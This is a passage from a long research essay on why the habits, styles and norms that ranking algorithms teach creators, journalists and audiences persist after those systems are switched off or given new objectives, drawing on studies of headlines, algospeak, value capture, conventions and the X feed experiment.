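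Length is the most puzzling of these changes, because longer headlines do not consistently get more clicks. They did better at Upworthy and modestly better in Chartbeat's early analysis, but slightly worse in the much larger sample that Hagar and colleagues studied. A Dutch case suggests that journalists may lengthen headlines anyway. Kuiken, Schuth and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Headlines of Newspaper Articles in a Digital Environment*, studied Blendle, which sold individual newspaper and magazine articles and promoted about a dozen in a daily email. Click-through rates rose sharply when Blendle's editors began rewriting the original headlines for these emails, and the editors kept refining their intuition by studying the clicks.

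Kuiken and colleagues compared 1,828 original headlines with their rewritten versions. In one case, "How predictable is the weather?" became "Why is the weather forecast so often wrong?" Most of the clickbait features they examined were associated with more clicks, but no model could predict from those features how well a headline would do. According to Nickl and colleagues, the editors also made headlines longer, which had no effect on clicks.

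Selection by a test probably doesn't explain the longer headlines, because the editors wrote them themselves and the data contain only one rewritten version of each. The editors studied clicks closely and wanted more of them, yet they still wrote longer headlines, though the added length brought no more clicks. They may have thought that longer headlines worked, or the headlines may have grown because the editors were adding "why" and names for other reasons. The comparison doesn't show that anyone's style changed over time, since other people wrote the originals for print.

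## Why one person keeps a learned behaviour

Blendle's editors wrote longer headlines although the extra length brought no clicks. A creator or editor might keep doing something like this because they haven't discovered that it is useless, because they do it without thinking, or because they have come to want whatever the ranking system rewards. These explanations lead to different predictions about what they will do after the system is switched off.

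### Repeating an AI's mistakes without the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, studied what people do after they stop receiving advice from a faulty AI. Participants diagnosed an imaginary disease from images of tissue samples, each a grid of dark and light cells. Half learned that mostly dark cells meant disease, and half learned the opposite. Some also saw a recommendation above each image, supposedly from an AI. In the longer version of the task, the AI classified 50 of 60 images correctly and got all ten that had 40 per cent dark cells wrong. People working alone got only about 6 per cent of those ten wrong.

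In one experiment, the recommendations then stopped and everyone sorted 25 more images unaided. In another, half the participants had the AI's advice for the first 40 images and the other half had it for the last 40. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the test with wrong advice about images that had 60 per cent dark cells. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

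| Experiment | With the AI's advice | Afterwards, without it | People who had received no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 people | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, 162 people | 35% | 24% | 6% |

Another 81 people in the 2026 experiment first read a warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. After the advice stopped, their error rate was 15 per cent, not significantly different from that of either other group.

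Vicente and Matute suggest two reasons why the errors continued. People who had relied on the AI may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a slightly wrong rule from it. The researchers point out that if inattention were the whole explanation, the errors should have fallen steadily once people worked without the AI, but in the 197-person experiment they did not. That experiment also included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which the AI had never advised. People who had worked with the AI put an average of 3.72 of these in the category it had wrongly favoured, compared with 2.65 for people who had not. This looks more like a learned rule than a lapse of attention. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent the errors, since 81 per cent of participants said they had noticed some.

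The experiments show persistence only over minutes. Sessions in the 2026 experiment took about 13 minutes. Vicente and Matute describe right-or-wrong feedback only for the practice images, so participants may have had no way to catch their errors except by looking more closely at the images. A creator, by contrast, gets a view count for every video. The AI also gave people specific answers, while a ranking system only shows some posts to more people than others.

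Some evidence comes from outside this task. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, across a range of tasks.

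### Avoiding a word that has become safe

People who avoid something after a bad experience get no new evidence about it, so they don't find out if they have underestimated it. If they have overestimated something, they keep choosing it and soon learn better. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will not sit on a cold one either. They offered it as an alternative to the usual view that people avoid risk and resist change because of their temperament.

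Algospeak is an example. Suppose the plain word "kill" is worth 1.0 to a creator when the platform does not penalize it and 0.4 when it does, while the substitute "unalive" is always worth 0.9. The creator learns by the update rule given earlier, with a learning rate α of 0.5, so each result moves the creator's estimate halfway towards the value just received.

| Event | Creator's estimate of "kill" | Word the creator now prefers |
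|---|---|---|
| No penalty yet | 1.0 | "kill" |
| One penalized use | 0.7 | "unalive" |
| The penalty ends | 0.7 | "unalive" |
| First trial of "kill" after that | 0.85 | "unalive" |
| Second trial | 0.925 | "kill" |

The end of the penalty changes nothing by itself, because the creator is no longer using the word. Two trials would correct the estimate, which would take 40 posts on average if the creator experiments in one post out of 20. A creator who also tested the word once during the penalty would have an estimate of 0.55 and would need three trials, or 60 posts. A creator who never experiments will not return to the word. Each "unalive" loses the creator only 0.1, which is too little to notice amid the normal variation in view counts.

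The creator's estimate would have fallen to 0.7 even without a penalty if one video with the word "kill" had earned only 0.4 by chance. A friend's warning could have the same effect on someone who had never used the word.

A rewarded behaviour is easier to unlearn. Suppose a creator ends each video with a question, which is worth 1.0 while the ranking system counts comments heavily, and an ordinary ending is worth 0.9. The platform then stops counting comments, and the value of the question falls to 0.4. Because the creator is still asking it, the next video lowers their estimate of its value to 0.7, below that of an ordinary ending, and they drop the question. This takes one post instead of 40, with the same learning rate and values.

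People therefore find out when something they do gets worse, but not when something they avoid gets better. If so, habits of avoidance that a ranking system taught through penalties should last longer than styles it taught through rewards. This is an inference from the learning model, and researchers have not observed it in creators or journalists.

People do not always respond promptly to disappointing results. Participants in *Confidence Freeze* (2026) switched on 51 per cent of trials after two losses in a row, compared with 32 per cent when they had not just lost. But those with a high rate of success responded noticeably less to runs of losses. A creator whose first videos were hits might likewise keep the same style through a long decline.

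Someone who repeats a rewarded behaviour also learns only how well that behaviour works. MrBeast, for example, could not learn from years of open-mouthed thumbnails how closed-mouth ones would have performed. If a style still does reasonably well after a platform changes its objective, the people using it may never discover that something else now does better.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that people who cut down on something without giving it up can also go on underestimating it. In one example, an option's true average result is zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if those two results averaged above zero, or once more if they did not. If the first two results average 1, the learner's overall average will typically end up at about 0.17, because ten new results dilute the lucky start. If they average −1, it will typically end up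 at about −0.67, because only one new result is added. If the results have a standard deviation of 1, about 59 per cent of learners finish with an average below zero, although all of them averaged their results correctly. The bias shrinks as trials accumulate.

That last point makes it hard to explain all algospeak this way. The film narrators in Zhao's study mostly kept using the plain words, so they had plenty of experience with them. They could still have misread their results, but the hot stove effect better explains the behaviour of people who have given up a word completely.

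### Habits and their cues

A creator may keep ending videos with "What do you think?" because reaching the end of the script prompts the question, even if they no longer have a reason to ask it. Psychologists call a behaviour goal-directed when a person does it for its result, and a habit when a familiar cue triggers it whether or not the person still wants the result.

To tell habits from goal-directed actions in animals, researchers make the reward worthless. They might train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the rat ill after it eats that food so it no longer wants it. If the rat still presses the lever as often as before, the pressing is a habit. A comparable test would be to convince the creator that comments no longer help a video and see whether they stop asking the question. This meaning of "habit" is narrower than the one in Turner and colleagues' models, where it refers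 to a steady posting pace.

When a platform turns off its ranking system, the cues remain, because the creator still has the same camera and the same kind of script. So even a creator who knows that the question no longer brings views may keep asking it for a while.

The habit should then weaken through extinction, in which a behaviour declines as it is repeated without its reward. But during extinction the animal learns to hold back in a particular setting without losing the original learning, as Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. Bouton's laboratory trains animals in Skinner boxes, which are chambers for learning experiments, and creates different settings by using boxes that differ in location, smell, texture and appearance. After an animal stops responding in one box, moving it to another can bring the old response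 back. Psychologists call this renewal.

*Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) describes two other ways for an extinguished behaviour to return. Spontaneous recovery is its return after a break, and resurgence is its return when the behaviour that replaced it starts to be rewarded less. A creator who had dropped the closing question might therefore ask it again after a summer off, or when the short tutorials they had switched to began losing viewers.

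New settings may be especially likely to revive old habits. *Minding the Gap*, a paper on treating addiction, notes that learned responses spread easily to new settings, whereas extinction often remains tied to the place where it happened. By analogy, a creator who had stopped asking the question on YouTube could start again on a podcast, even if no algorithm ranked the podcast. *The Need to Distinguish between "Lapse" and "Relapse"*, a paper on treating severe problem behaviour, describes lapses as temporary increases that clinicians can remedy by continuing an effective treatment. A creator's old question should also fade again if it brings no reward.

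Someone who quits a platform does not go through extinction, because they stop the behaviour instead of performing it without a reward. If they return two years later, the old habit may be largely intact. Switching off a ranking system also doesn't create the clean conditions of a laboratory, because viewers can still reward the old behaviour with likes and comments. Even before the switch, the rewards would have been irregular, and behaviours learned through irregular rewards usually take longer to extinguish.

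Much of what producers learn is also too deliberate to be a habit in this sense. Making a thumbnail can involve several people and many drafts, and disguising one character in a caption takes extra effort. Greetings, closing lines and favourite turns of phrase are more likely to be habits. Even these may not be permanent, since Bouton reports that habits can become goal-directed again.

### When the number becomes the goal

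A ranking system may also change what a person wants. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a couple who wore Fitbits, which count steps, on a long European holiday with friends. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their step target for the day. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

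He calls this value capture. It happens when someone has rich or half-formed values and finds a simpler version, usually a number, in their surroundings. They then let that version dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own circumstances. His other examples include people who join Twitter to meet others and come to care more about likes, and newspapers that pursue pageviews over what they consider newsworthy.

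Nguyen does not count every use of a number as capture. For example, someone might aim for more steps to feel healthier, check after a few months whether it was working, and stop if it wasn't. He also describes a less obvious form, application capture, in which people still describe their values as before but use the number to judge whether they have lived up to them. An editor might sincerely say that good journalism matters most but use clicks to decide which stories were good, so a survey of editors' values would not detect the capture.

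Value capture could outlast a ranking system without preserving any of the behaviour it taught. Suppose someone who writes outraged posts has come to care mainly about likes. The platform switches to a chronological feed but still displays likes, and calm posts begin to earn more of them. This person will soon write calmer posts but still want likes as much as ever. An observer who looked only at the posts might conclude that the old system had no lasting effect on the person.

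It is harder to say what would happen if the likes disappeared too. Nguyen thinks numbers are tempting because they make success clear and easy to explain to other people. He also describes a technology's scores as part of a value system that the technology sustains. If that is right, a person might lose interest in likes once the platform stops showing them. But someone who has forgotten what they wanted before might look for another number to pursue.

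Nguyen's evidence comes from metrics that were still in use. One of his main cases is sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's study of the *U.S. News & World Report* law school rankings. Schools that fell in the rankings quickly lost donations and applicants, so administrators had to pursue a higher rank whatever they personally valued. But most prospective students seemed to care about rank for its own sake.

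The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry describes another case, the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Governments came to care deeply about moving up the list, although doing so brought no concrete reward. This is better evidence that a number can become a goal, though a high rank presumably still brought prestige. Neither case shows what people do after a ranking ends.

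Nguyen's own career shows that a person can stop caring about a ranking that still exists. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says he entered philosophy because he loved its big questions, but became obsessed with journal and department rankings and "started writing philosophy that bored me". According to 99% Invisible, he nearly left the profession after ten years, then gave up on the metrics and followed his curiosity. He opens his 2026 book *The Score* with this story.

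This is one case, and the person in it thinks about values professionally. The book does not offer others a reliable way to stop playing somebody else's game, as its subtitle puts it. Nguyen writes of doing so, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Book Review*). One difficulty may be that people do not see that they have a choice. Nguyen argues in *Objectivity Laundering* that numbers look so objective that people fail to notice they could have valued something else.

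An unsigned reply, *Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, argues that people may reflect earlier than Nguyen supposes. Someone who buys a Fitbit may have already thought about their health, decided that they needed a push, and chosen to let the step count guide them, much as people decide once to eat the same breakfast every day. According to the reply, following the metric is acceptable if they adopted it willingly and check from time to time that their reasons still hold.

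Nguyen would agree about many such people, since anyone who makes these checks and acts on them is using the number as a tool and is not captured. But he has heard many Fitbit users say they began this way and realized years later that they had forgotten their original goal. He also argues that people can consent to adopting a value that suits them badly. He was miserable when he went rock climbing to advance up the standard difficulty scale, and he began to enjoy it only when he looked for elegant climbs instead.

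The reply also questions whether part of Nguyen's argument adds anything to the familiar economics of misaligned incentives, in which an organization rewards people for serving its interests instead of their own. The difference between capture and ordinary incentives matters a great deal after removal, because an editor who only wanted a bonus would stop pursuing clicks when the bonus ended. Most of Nguyen's examples could be explained by either, because the people in them had something to gain from a good score.

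Giving a ranking system a better objective might not free someone whose values it has captured. If the system switched from clicks to watch time, a creator who cared only about clicks might come to care only about watch time. Nguyen doubts that any institution's metric would make a good personal value, because an institution needs a measure that works the same way for everyone and cannot adjust it to each person's life.

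### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose three creators write "unalive" after a platform has stopped penalizing "kill". One has never tried "kill" again, one writes "unalive" out of habit, and one chose it because they care about views more than anything else. Their behaviour should diverge when their circumstances change.

| Change | Untested belief | Habit | Caring most about views |
|---|---|---|---|
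| A source they trust says "kill" is safe | Returns to "kill" | Still slips into "unalive" for a while | Uses whichever word now gets more views |
| They write a private letter | Writes "kill" | May write "unalive" if the topic is enough of a cue | Has no reason to prefer "unalive" |
| The platform hides all view counts | Keeps writing "unalive" | Keeps writing "unalive" | Stops caring which word to use, or looks for another number |

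One person may fit more than one of these descriptions. A creator who cares mainly about views has a reason not to try the word "kill", since that post might get fewer views. If this fear makes them experiment in one post out of 100 instead of one in 20, the average wait in the worked example rises from 40 posts to 200. After writing "unalive" in nearly 200 posts, they may do it by habit, and could continue for a time even after learning that "kill" is safe.

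## Why groups keep a learned behaviour

A creator who knows that "kill" is safe may still write "unalive" because viewers and fellow creators expect it. A group can therefore keep a behaviour that each member would give up if the others did. It can also lose a behaviour that every member learned well, because members leave and newcomers may not pick it up.

### A steady drift back

In the simplest model of a group, people return to their old ways at a fixed rate. Suppose that 20 per cent of headlines are teasers when no ranking system rewards them, and that such a system has raised the share to 80 per cent. After the platform switches the system off, the gap between the current share and the original 20 per cent shrinks by a tenth each month. The share falls to 74 per cent after one month and 69 per cent after two. After a year, 28 per cent of the initial gap remains (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28), so the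 share is still 37 per cent.

This model comes up in the theory of performative prediction, which deals with predictions that change the behaviour they predict. The stateless version that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe leaves no room for drift, because earlier models have no effect in it. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, gave the population a memory. They write its response as

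d′ = Tr(d; θ)

Here θ is the platform's current model, d is the distribution of behaviour in the previous round (the share of people who do each thing), and d′ is the distribution that follows. Tr is the transition map, the rule for getting from d to d′.

Steady drift is one such rule. Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, give the distribution after an institution has made a decision x and kept to it for n rounds:

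λⁿp + (1 − λⁿ)D(x)

p is the starting distribution, D(x) is the distribution people would eventually settle into, and λ is the fraction of the previous distribution that carries over each round. In the main example, x is the decision to do without the ranking system, λ is 0.9 and n is 12.

Ray and colleagues offer two interpretations of λ. A fraction 1 − λ of people may find out about the change in each round, or past experience may keep influencing people who already know. In one of their examples, on-street parking, drivers may react slowly to a new price because they haven't heard of it or because changing their routine is a nuisance. Creators could be slow to react when a ranking algorithm is switched off for the same reasons.

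News of a change may also reach some groups later than others. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, the first group responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. With four equal groups, three quarters of people would still be responding to the old system in the first round after its removal, half in the second, a quarter in the third and nobody in the fourth. Creators who can afford a guild's log of platform changes might be in the first group, while those who rely on gossip might be in the last.

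In both examples the past eventually stops mattering. Brown and colleagues guarantee this with an assumption: if two populations with different histories face the same model, the difference between them shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. Each model then has exactly one resting point, and people end up there whatever they did before. Without this kind of condition, behaviour might swing back and forth forever even under an unchanging model. Brown and colleagues need the condition for their proofs and don't claim to have observed it in people. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops this assumption and lets behaviour depend in any way on every model deployed so far, with music platforms as an example. Its results concern whether a platform would gain by choosing a different model, so they don't show whether listeners' tastes would recover.

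### When it pays to match other people

A population can settle into more than one stable pattern of behaviour if people gain by doing what others do. A convention is a practice that each person follows partly because others follow and expect it. "Unalive" has partly become a convention, because so many creators use the word that viewers understand it.

Suppose creators choose between an optimized style, which a ranking system rewards, and a plain one. Let x be the share of creators who use the optimized style and b the bonus the platform gives that style. Each style is worth more when more creators use it, and the plain style has an intrinsic advantage of 0.2.

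- Value of the optimized style: x + b
- Value of the plain style: (1 − x) + 0.2

The optimized style pays when x + b is greater than 1.2 − x, which means when x is greater than (1.2 − b)/2.

With a bonus of 1.5, this threshold is −0.15, so the optimized style is the better choice even for the first person who tries it, and everyone eventually switches. When the bonus ends, the threshold rises to 0.6. Each creator now gets 1 from the optimized style and would get 0.2 by dropping it alone, so nobody has a reason to switch back, although all of them would get 1.2 if they switched together. If only half had adopted the style when the bonus ended, they would get 0.5 from it and could get 0.7 from the plain one. Some would leave, which would make the style worth less to the rest, and eventually everyone would return to the plain style.

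The same conditions, with no bonus for anyone, can therefore lead to two different outcomes, which Brown and colleagues' assumption rules out. The platform needs a bonus above 1.2 to establish the style when nobody uses it, and a penalty above 0.8 to dislodge it once everyone does. Between those values, what people do depends on what they did before, which is called hysteresis.

The timing of removal now matters much more than under steady drift. Suppose nobody uses the style at first, and each month a tenth of the people who would gain by switching do so. The table compares the two models a year after the bonus ends.

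| Bonus ends after | Share using the style at that point | A year later, with steady drift | A year later, if matching pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 57% | 16% | 16% |
| 9 months | 61% | 17% | 89% |
| 24 months | 92% | 26% | 98% |

Under steady drift, each extra month of the bonus adds about one percentage point to the share of people still using the style a year later. If people benefit from matching each other, the ninth month takes the group past the threshold, and the style keeps spreading without the bonus.

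Real groups have no such sharp line, because people differ in how much they care about matching. Suppose everyone has adopted the style, but a tenth of creators don't care what others do. They drop it as soon as the bonus ends, but the style survives because 90 per cent still use it. If 45 per cent don't care, the share falls to 55 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the others drop the style too, even though everyone had adopted it.

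For some styles, matching what others do has no benefit or is a disadvantage. The shocked faces on thumbnails may have lost value as they spread, and under the model, there is no reason to expect such a style to persist. Matching could help or hurt a headline, since readers may find a familiar form easier to follow, but the headline also competes with those around it.

In the laboratory game used for *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, players earned 100 points for keeping to the current norm, while a player who switched alone earned 20. Economists often analyse such situations with threshold models, in which a person's willingness to break a norm depends on the proportion of others who have already broken it (VoxEU, *social tipping points and forecasting norm change*). In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and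 Siegenthaler (2021) gradually changed the preferences of members of small laboratory societies. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96 per cent of these societies. When participants set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted.

But people may also keep a bad norm because they misjudge one another. *‘Everybody’s doing it’* (2020) compares two explanations for why bad norms persist. The first is that nobody gains by changing alone, even when people know what others want. The second, known as pluralistic ignorance, is that the norm depends on people being unsure what others want. The experiment clearly supported the second. This suggests that real groups might be less stuck than the creators in the model above, who know exactly what they would gain by switching together but still don't switch. If many creators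 dislike "unalive" but think that others prefer it, they could give it up more easily than its popularity implies.

The threat that produced a norm may affect how long the norm lasts. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* describes a 30-day experiment in which groups could cooperate to avoid a shared loss. Higher risk led to stronger norms, and these norms eroded less when the risk changed. Platform penalties might produce lasting norms of avoidance in the same way, although creators usually lose advertising revenue individually rather than as a group.

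### Passing the behaviour to newcomers

A behaviour outlasts the members who first learned it only if new members pick it up. In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell studied this using a visual illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. They filled most of the places in a small group with confederates, who publicly exaggerated how far the light had moved, and the other members went along. The researchers then replaced the confederates with naive participants, and later replaced those participants with others. The exaggeration survived several rounds of replacement after the last confederate had left, but gradually shrank until people were giving normal estimates again.

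Caldwell and Eve (2014) report in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* that Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone could not sustain an arbitrary belief against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction". The group's estimates seem to have drifted steadily in that direction. On this view, a persistent tradition must have some value of its own. However, each participant could compare the group's estimates with what they saw, whereas creators have no similar way to check whether a word is safe.

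Caldwell and Eve tested whether people copy more when they can't easily tell what works. They asked 100 people, in chains of five, to build the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and modelling clay. Each person first saw photographs of the two previous towers in their chain. The researchers had built the towers in the first photographs, using a square design for half the chains and a three-legged one for the others. Everyone earned more for a taller tower, but the researchers told some of them that it would have to survive several minutes of structural tests before it was measured. Instead of running tests, an experimenter sat beside the tower for five minutes without touching it.

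People who expected the tests copied more. Caldwell and Eve counted how many of four features of the original design each tower kept. In chains that began with the square design, the last three builders, who had never seen the originals, kept an average of 2.5 features if they expected tests and 1.1 if they did not. The square design was the worse of the two, since chains that began with it built shorter towers. Believing that results were unpredictable was enough to make people keep the worse design for longer.

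This is directly relevant to creators, who have good reason to find a ranking system's rewards unpredictable. If a platform replaces one opaque system with another, newcomers may keep copying the styles that succeeded under the old one. However, the chains were only five people long, and the original design was already fading in both conditions.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people would pass on a strategy that they got from an algorithm. In the study, 177 people looked for routes through small networks. Each move gained or lost points, and players had 15 seconds to choose eight moves. People often ignore a route that begins with a large loss, even if it leads to larger gains, so the researchers built an algorithm with the opposite bias and tuned it to score about as well as a person. For each of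 800 networks they ran two chains of eight players, in which each player watched the previous player's route before choosing their own. In one chain, the algorithm was the second player.

In networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person immediately after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than expected. The next person scored about 13 points more, which could be chance, and later players gained nothing. People copied fewer moves from the algorithm than from a human who had scored equally well. They didn't know which routes came from an algorithm, so a general distrust of machines cannot be the reason. They were also less inclined to copy humans whose routes included large losses, which suggests they disliked the strategy itself.

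Brinkmann and colleagues then simulated longer exposure. A single algorithm near the start of a chain made no lasting difference, but the benefit persisted when algorithms kept appearing at random places along the chain. While it is running, a ranking system that continually shows people new examples of a style is more like the second case.

Three years later, some of the same researchers got a different result. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) studied 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight first-generation players were machines trained on the task. The best strategy was again to accept early losses for later gains. It could earn up to 2,650 points, while always taking the best immediate reward earned at most 2,000. Only one of the 600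 people in the all-human populations discovered it. Of the 15 populations that began with machines, nine kept the strategy in every later generation and six lost it.

In each generation after the machines, about 30 to 50 per cent of players also described the strategy in written notes that they knew nobody would pass on. This goes beyond copying moves, and the researchers call it internalization, although the strategy still earned these players money.

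Several differences between the experiments could explain the opposite results. In the 2022 experiment, each player saw one predecessor play one network. In the 2025 experiment, players could compare the average scores of five predecessors and choose whom to learn from, and they then practised on four networks with feedback. Of the first learners, 90 per cent chose a machine. In a simulation accompanying the 2025 experiment, machines had no lasting effect when people learned from a random predecessor instead of the best one.

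The 2025 strategy was also much better than what people did on their own, and the score that rewarded it stayed in place after the machines were gone. It most resembles a headline style that still gets clicks after the tests stop. A style that had lost its advantage would be more like Jacobs and Campbell's exaggerated estimates, which faded. But people can judge an advantage only by what they can see, so if a newsroom still displays only clicks, a misleading headline can look like the best one to copy.

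### Style guides, job roles and dashboards

Organizations can keep a behaviour going even if each member would soon forget it. Suppose a newsroom replaces a fifth of its staff every year, everyone at the start writes in a style learned from headline tests, and those who stay never change. After five years, two thirds of the original staff will have left. If newcomers don't learn the style, 33 per cent of the staff will still use it. If a style guide and some training lead nine in ten newcomers to adopt it, the figure will be 93 per cent, and it will never fall below 90.

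Newcomers can follow such a guide without seeing the test results behind its rules. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* suggests how the original reason for a rule can become less important. People passed stories down chains of four generations, and new norms emerged along the way. The stories began with practical warnings, such as that purple berries are poisonous to yellow creatures called Glerks. A newsroom could likewise turn "this wording did badly in March" into "we don't write headlines like that".

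Job roles can preserve a goal as well as a style. An audience editor hired to increase a newsroom's traffic has the job of arguing for headlines that get clicks. When the headline tests end, the editor loses one source of evidence but keeps the job, and probably still has traffic figures to cite. The newsroom may also have hired and promoted people who are good at writing such headlines, and they will use that skill in decisions the tests never covered.

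A dashboard still shows which stories are popular after the ranking algorithm is switched off, so an editor who uses it to decide what to promote does part of the algorithm's work by hand. In her 2021 book *All the News That's Fit to Click*, the sociologist Caitlin Petre found that news organizations gave their staff very different access to metrics. Gawker displayed its most popular posts on a large screen in the office, whereas The New York Times largely restricted traffic data to editors at the time. If both had stopped testing headlines, Gawker's writers would still have seen which posts were most popular.

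People can also respond to the same figures differently. In *Metrics at Work* (2020), the sociologist Angèle Christin compared a news site in New York with one in Paris that used the same traffic software. In New York, editors followed the figures closely and writers mostly left that to them. In Paris, writers were more critical of clicks but also more preoccupied with them. If the New York site had dropped its dashboard, the biggest change would probably have been to its editors' routines. In Paris, losing the dashboard might have affected how writers judged their own work. These are guesses, because neither book is about what happens after a newsroom removes its metrics.

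Someone who keeps to the old style because of a style guide, a job or a dashboard need not have internalized it.

### What stays in the data

An old ranking rule can also leave effects in a platform's data, because the recommender learns from what people watched while the rule was in force. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a temporary boost on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos encouraging people to go to bed. For about a week, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost ended for each person after they had received one reminder.

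The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the boosted group with 100,000 others. By their weekly estimates, late-night use was 13.8 per cent higher in the boosted group during the campaign and still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks after it ended. Only 18 per cent of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

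Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender learned from the campaign. Before it, the system had rarely shown some people celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they liked them. The reminders produced that evidence, and later updates changed what these people saw. During the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was about 4 per cent larger than in the comparison group, and books' share was about 2 per cent smaller. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted ranking did not cover, stayed the same.

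The researchers could not look inside the recommender, so they used changes in people's feeds to infer what it had learned. Their explanation doesn't fit well with the share of celebrity videos themselves, which rose by only 0.6 per cent after the campaign, much less than the share of games. Alternatively, some people may have got used to staying up later and wanted different videos at that hour, and the recommender adjusted to them. Both explanations could be true, since a person's new habits and the system's updates can reinforce each other. In either case, removing the boost did not restore the previous feed.

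The experiment measured viewers' behaviour, but the same mechanism could affect producers. If a platform boosts a style for a year, its recommender will collect a year of evidence about who watches that style and much less about the alternatives. Removing the boost would leave that evidence in place, so creators who kept the style might still earn a reward for it.

Records of old headline tests can preserve what readers clicked on even more faithfully. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained a small language model on Upworthy archive tests from before October 2014, then had it pick the headline that got more clicks in each of 2,892 pairs from later tests. Training raised its accuracy from 53.7 per cent, little better than chance, to 86.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model without this training, scored 72.1 per cent.

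Training also corrected the model's bias towards headlines that asked a question, a style that reduced clicks. In one pair, the untrained model chose "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?", which had a click-through rate of 0.27 per cent. The trained model chose the other headline, a statement about a superhero's mental illness, which had a rate of 1.20 per cent.

Jung and An used only pairs with a statistically clear winner, so the trained model would do worse on typical headlines. Their latest tests are from April 2015, about half a year after the training data end, so they are weak evidence of how well the model would predict clicks today. But a publisher that had stopped testing could still use such a model to choose headlines. The publisher would then be selecting for what Upworthy's readers clicked on in 2013 and 2014, even if none of its editors had ever worked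 with a headline test.

A stored model like this keeps exactly the same preferences until someone retrains it, which corresponds to a λ of 1 in Ray and colleagues' formula. Neither steady drift nor the value of matching others applies to it.

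## What happened when ranking systems were switched off or given new objectives

Platforms have switched off or redirected ranking systems many times, but researchers have seldom recorded how people behaved both before and after. The best experiments studied audiences, testing whether people's political views changed when a platform stopped ranking their feeds. The evidence on producers is mostly accounts of what happened after a ranking system's objective changed, plus counts from two sites with public records where something changed suddenly.

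### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let its users choose between a "For you" feed, which its algorithm filled and ordered, and a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, through the polling firm YouGov, and asked which feed each person already used. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people answered questions about politics. Some also let the researchers record their feeds and the accounts they followed.

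Of these people, 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 1,206 on the chronological one. Comparing people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one with people who stayed on the chronological feed gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. Comparing people who moved off the algorithmic feed with people who stayed on it gives the effect of switching it off. The table shows both effects in standard deviations.

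| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative attitudes to policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

People who switched the algorithm on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinion back on any of these subjects.

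Switching off had no statistically significant effect on attitudes, and the study was large enough to rule out a full reversal, which would have been −0.12. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.03 to +0.06.

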